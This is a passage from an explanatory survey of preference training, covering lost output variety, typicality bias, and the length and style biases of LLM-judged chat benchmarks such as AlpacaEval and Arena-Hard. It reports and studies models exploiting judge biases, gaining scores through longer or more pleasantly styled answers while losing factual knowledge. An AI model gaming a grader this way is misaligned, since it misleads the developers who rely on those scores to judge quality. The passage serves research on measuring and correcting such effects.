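However, raters chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have become conspicuous enough to put people off. They had seen a similar reaction to "delve" in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), which recruited 201 participants from India. Raters who worked before these words became notorious may have judged them differently, but testing today's raters can't show whether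 they did.

### A taste for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a more general cause, which they call typicality bias. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this taste, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward an answer for being typical as well as for being good:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

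The reward's first term is the answer's real usefulness, and the second rises with the answer's probability under the starting model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best RLHF policy raises the starting model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β. When several answers are equally useful, only this power changes their relative probabilities, and the most likely answer gains probability at the expense of the rest.

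Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings by forming 6,874 pairs of answers from the public dataset HelpSteer. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, and the answer with the higher probability under a base model tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

These numbers can't be put directly into the formula, because the researchers measured log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer. If the per-token figure is an average, the same bias amounts to an α of about 0.03 for a 20-token joke. The table shows how this bias affects three equally funny jokes at β = 0.1.

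| α in the formula | γ | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.0285 (0.57 divided by 20 tokens) | 1.285 | 54.7% | 28.4% | 16.9% |
| 0.57 (taken at face value) | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The second row shows a mild narrowing and the third a near-total collapse, so the ratings support the direction of the effect much better than its strength. Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. The more probable one may be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it.

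Typicality bias favours text that is already likely under the starting model. It can explain why a chatbot tells everyone the same coffee joke, but it is a poor explanation for goblins, which are unlikely in a sentence about ovens, or for "nuanced", which Llama Base almost never wrote. Habits like these need a reward that favours the rare word or the style around it, or training data that already contain it.

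### Less variety between answers

The narrowing goes beyond single words. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) provided early controlled evidence of this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, using the Reddit summaries and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between summaries, showed no real difference.

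The researchers also took one summary from each post and compared these with one another. The loss of variety was smaller here, but it is closer to the goblin problem because it means that the model's writing becomes more uniform whatever the subject. The reward model alone did not cause the loss, since when the researchers used it to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the chosen texts were about as varied as the SFT model's usual output, or more so. A stronger KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, although in theory it should have kept the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

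The evidence does not extend to every kind of answer. Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in initial tests on general instructions, perhaps because their measures suit short texts.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training is responsible for the loss of variety. Work cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* found that SFT preserves variety and DPO reduces it. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of training Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, on a scale up to 100%. The base model scored 45.4%, falling to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so SFT and DPO each roughly halved variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text they should imitate, and that SFT can correct either too much or too little variety.

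Prompting can recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five answers with their probabilities, instead of one answer at a time. On the Tulu poems, this kept variety at about 30% after every stage. On a scale from 1 to 4, human raters scored the variety of jokes at 1.83 with ordinary requests and 3.01 with the new prompt, but asking for five jokes without probabilities scored 2.93. Asking for probabilities helped more with poems and stories. A prompt like this addresses repetition among answers to one request, and there is little reason to expect it to remove a pet word from answers to different requests.

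### Whether a verbal habit counts as degeneration

The goblins are much less severe than the loops and word salad described in earlier sections. The sentences containing them were grammatical and often useful, and some users enjoyed the goblins. Human writers have favourite words too, so the term "degenerate" would be useless if it covered every favourite word.

The habit is still arguably related to the more serious failures, though milder. As in those failures, a reward overvalued something, which made the goblins more frequent, and the usual scores did not reveal the problem. The habit may be charming at first, but it becomes tiresome when repeated across many answers, and it affects a very large number of people because they all use the same model.

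Loss of variety is likewise a fault only for some requests. Answers should vary when a hundred people ask for a joke, but not when they ask for the boiling point of water. A frequently used word is also not necessarily a tic. When OpenAI checked its training data for other overused animals, it found that most mentions of frogs were appropriate in context.

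## Chat benchmarks graded by language models

Developers who propose a new preference-optimisation method often support it with scores from AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard or MT-Bench, where a language model grades the answers. Such a grader, called an LLM judge, costs much less than human raters and usually ranks chat models similarly. But LLM judges have biases, most notably towards long answers, and training can fit a model to those biases without making its answers more accurate.

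### How the three benchmarks work

AlpacaEval contains 805 instructions that resemble requests to an early chatbot demo. The tested model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares the two answers in random order and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model scores 50% if the judge rates its answers as equal to the baseline's.

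The 500 questions in Arena-Hard are more difficult. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how the original version works. The judge writes its own answer to the question, reasons about the two answers it is comparing, and gives one of five verdicts, ranging from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, because judges can favour an answer for its position. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 verdicts into a score. The second version of Arena-Hard adds 250 creative writing requests.

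MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In its usual form, GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to a baseline.

Developers check these benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena. Visitors to the site put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site uses the votes to rank the models.

### Judges and training data with the same tastes

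A judge's preferences are especially likely to affect the scores of preference-tuned models, because their training data often come from a similar judge. For example, GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback. A model trained on those ratings learns to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly, and a GPT-4 judge may then evaluate it. This is another case of metric interference, except that training and evaluation share a judge's preferences rather than a translation metric's errors.

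Some researchers use an LLM judge directly as the reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way placed second on both parts of Arena-Hard's second version.

### Longer answers after RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF came from answer length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They then grouped the answers by length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Any gain that disappeared in this comparison came from the shift towards longer answers.

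They also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a chosen length, whatever their content. LLM judges compared the models trained with each reward against the SFT model.

| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after RLHF | Reward gain due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
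| Stack | 203 → 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight SFT answers, the win rates were only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only training. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty pushed the length-trained model towards more descriptive writing, since padding and loops would have moved it further from its starting point.

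The reward models relied heavily on length. On WebGPT, the standard model chose the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, and its scores had a 0.72 correlation with length. Balancing the training pairs by length removed the correlation but lowered accuracy to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Some of the preference for length may be justified, because a longer answer can contain more useful information.

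### Length in DPO

A few months later, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, found the same problem in direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. The preferred answers were only 5% to 8% longer than the rejected ones on average, but the DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

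The gap arose because the model's implicit reward, the score s(y) multiplied by β, had little or no correlation with length on the training pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on the model's own answers. Anyone who checked only the preference data for length bias would therefore have greatly underestimated the problem.

Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO loss, where |y| is an answer's length in tokens:

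$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y^+)-s(y^-)]+\alpha\,(|y^+|-|y^-|)\big)$$

With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1, which cuts the pair's initial influence on training from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the influence rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

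On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The length-corrected run improved more slowly but finished with a higher win rate, less than 40% of the KL divergence, and answers about half as long. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later proposed another corrected loss and reported answers 10% to 40% shorter.

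### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A benchmark can also correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They predict the judge's preference with a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

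θ measures how strong the model is relative to the baseline. Δℓ is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of that difference, while φ measures how much the difference affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra words. γ_x measures how difficult instruction x is, and ψ how strongly that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

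The calculation has three steps.

1. A regression on all the models in the leaderboard estimates the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. These values then stay fixed.
2. A separate regression for each model estimates θ, φ and ψ from the judge's 805 verdicts.
3. The length difference Δℓ is set to zero, with everything else unchanged. The average of the predicted probabilities is the length-controlled win rate.

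In an invented example that ignores differences in difficulty, a model has θ = −0.5 and φ = 1, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term adds 0.76, so the judge prefers this model 56.5% of the time. Without that term, the win rate is 37.8%, so the model appears to beat the baseline only because its answers are longer.

After the correction, telling a model to write longer answers raised its score less. The table shows win rates when the model was told to be concise, told nothing about length, or told to give as much detail as possible.

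| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | Original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1 | Length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Claude 2.1's score still varied by 12 points after the correction. The detailed answers may really have been better, or the regression may have removed only part of the bias.

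Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The models that fell furthest in rank were open models trained with RLHF. One Mistral model trained with DPO dropped eight places, while an older version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose 20. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

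The correction does not remove a judge's bias toward lists or its own writing, although the same regression could include terms for them. It also does not check facts, so a false answer of the right length keeps its full score. The researchers also found that answers with almost no content can score far higher than they deserve. The agreement with Chatbot Arena is limited evidence of accuracy because, as the researchers note, visitors may also judge by surface features.

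### Style and factual accuracy

Feuer and colleagues asked Arena-Hard's judge to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, and to give an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. These correlations don't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge's overall verdict may have influenced its style rating.

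In a second experiment, the researchers altered all of the highest-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again.

| Change to every answer | Fall in Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Wording compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

An important factual error lowered the score far less than a change of tone did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because sarcasm affects the whole answer and the error only one claim. GPT-4o mini may also have missed some errors that a stronger judge would notice. Still, a model trained to score well with this judge would gain much more from a pleasant tone than from getting such facts right.

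The same study compared models before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. All the models started from Llama-3-8B but had SFT on different datasets. Each of the first three scores is an average over benchmarks with known correct answers.

| SFT data | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| Tulu | DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
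| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| Magpie | DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| UltraChat | DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered world knowledge in every case. The knowledge losses were only one to two points but exceeded the reported margins of error. Knowledge benchmarks don't count false claims in long answers, and many reward guessing. Even so, these results show that a large rise in a judge's score can accompany a slight loss of knowledge.

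Human votes have a similar weakness. Across eight leading models, the correlation with HELM, a collection of tests with known answers, was 0.40 for Arena-Hard and only 0.68 for Chatbot Arena's human votes. Both figures are very uncertain with so few models, but part of the disagreement with HELM probably arises because what people like differs from what is correct, so a judge that copied people perfectly would not remove it.

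More recent studies find that judges differ in what they overvalue. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people and five judges compared 30 pairs of answers in which one answer used markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four judges chose the formatted answer 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of its four judges. It warns that choosing a judge by its agreement with people can conceal such differences.

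Specialist subjects can be harder to grade. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested language models on a Polish legal examination and found that an LLM judge's grades differed substantially from people's.

### PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on several qualities

A single win rate combines accuracy with tone, length and other qualities. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) graded several qualities separately in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, an EACL student workshop paper. They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO, DPO and two methods related to DPO: KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. For each quality, they used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether each answer was at least as good as a reference answer.

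The table shows results at a low temperature. "Familiar" prompts come from the same source as the training data. The new prompts come from AlpacaEval for factuality and conciseness, and from a separate safety dataset for harmful requests.

| Training | Factuality: familiar | Factuality: new | Conciseness: familiar | Conciseness: new | Harmful requests answered: familiar | Harmful requests answered: new |
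|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.1% | 62.0% | 66.3% | 53.4% | 17.4% | 91.4% |
| PPO | 76.2% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 58.4% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 63.4% | 49.0% | 31.7% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 65.8% | 43.0% | 37.8% | 4.5% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 80.3% | 64.2% | 65.0% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 50.1% |

KTO and ORPO looked nearly as safe as PPO on familiar prompts, but on new prompts they answered a third to a half of the harmful requests. The SFT model can't be compared fairly with the other four on safety, because it was the only one not trained on safety data.

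Janiak and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO generalise best on factuality. The differences are small on AlpacaEval. The two methods led by more on a set of harder instructions, but they also wrote the least concise answers. The paper's definition of factuality includes completeness, so the judge may have scored their answers higher partly for saying more.

The researchers graded Reddit summaries with a separate classifier that detects unsupported claims. At low temperature, all five models scored between 82.8% and 83.2%, so the apparent advantage disappeared. At a temperature of 1.0, the SFT model fell to 75.8%, while the other four stayed above 80%. The result at 1.0 is better evidence that preference training helped, but it shows little difference between the four methods.

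The claim that PPO best balances conciseness with helpful refusals is also uncertain. The paper's main results list PPO's conciseness as 64.2% on familiar prompts, but the error rate in another table implies 30.6%. The lower figure may come from an older PPO model that the paper also discusses.

Three annotators checked the judge's binary verdicts and agreed with 98.4% of them on safety, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The answers came from four widely used models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself. The check therefore measures how well the judge grades ordinary chat models, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge grades the models whose training the study compared.

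### The case for LLM judges

On clear questions, LLM judges are often very accurate. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 combinations of judge model, prompt and rating scale, and found that judges classified 96.5% of answers correctly on average. The average gap in accuracy between two judge models was 1.2 percentage points, but it rose to 12.7 on ambiguous items. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), AlpacaEval's developers had 20,000 human annotations to validate their judge against. Developers who want to compare dozens of training runs could not pay people to read every answer, so without a judge they often could not compare the runs at all.

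A reference answer gives the judge something to check facts against. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge with access to official answers to Korean legal questions agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It still accepted some generic answers that didn't name the responsible authority, and it sometimes marked down answers for being more specific than the official one.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that explicit criteria make judges more consistent. Separate grades can also show that a model gained on tone but lost on accuracy. However, telling a judge to put accuracy first may change the overall score very little. When Yorke (2026) did this on Arena-Hard in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the score moved by about half a point. All the questions concerned programming or mathematics, where the usual instructions may already favour correct answers.

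A panel of judges from different developers, like an ensemble of reward models, can average out a bias that only one of them has, such as favouring its own style, but not a bias they share. For all four judges in Feuer and colleagues' experiment, style correlated almost perfectly with the overall score, so averaging their scores would not have removed the correlation.

### Agreement across models and across checkpoints

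Most of the evidence for LLM judges comes from rankings of different models. Developers also use judges to choose between checkpoints of one model during training, which is a much harder test. Suppose a judge scores five unrelated models, and each score equals the answer's real quality, as people would rate it, plus a bonus for a particular style.

| Model | Quality | Style bonus | Judge's score |
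|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3 | 33 |
| B | 42 | 5 | 47 |
| C | 55 | 2 | 57 |
| D | 68 | 6 | 74 |
| E | 80 | 4 | 84 |

The judge ranks all five models exactly as people would, because they differ far more in quality than in style. A developer then trains model C on preferences that match the judge's.

| Checkpoint of model C | Quality | Style bonus | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 2 | 57 |
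| 100 steps | 58 | 6 | 64 |
| 200 steps | 57 | 11 | 68 |
| 300 steps | 54 | 18 | 72 |
| 400 steps | 50 | 25 | 75 |

People would choose the checkpoint at 100 steps, but the judge chooses the one at 400 steps, which is worse than the starting model. Across the five checkpoints, the rank correlation between the judge and people is −0.7. In the *ECHO* runs, ranking accuracy and an external reward model's judgments had a negative correlation of similar size.

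Comparing the judge's ranking of models with people's would hardly reveal the problem. If the final checkpoint replaced the original C in the first table, the judge would wrongly rank it just above D, but the rank correlation with people would still be 0.9.

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first because the people in their data showed a similar length bias. Dubois and colleagues write that once the benchmark became a leaderboard, systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

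Random variation makes close checkpoints even harder to separate. Yorke ran the same judge on the same answers three times at temperature zero. The overall score moved by about one point, but on average 21.2% of the questions changed between a win, a loss and a tie from one run to another. The tested model placed 11th, 7th and 11th among 28. Repeating the grading and averaging the results reduces this variation, but not the style bonus, which is the same every time.

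To find out whether a judge can choose checkpoints, a developer needs human comparisons between early and late checkpoints of the same run, ideally with answers of similar length and a separate fact check. If people prefer one checkpoint 55% of the time, the developer needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. That is nearly as many as AlpacaEval has instructions, but the developer could collect them once for each judge and training method instead of at every checkpoint.
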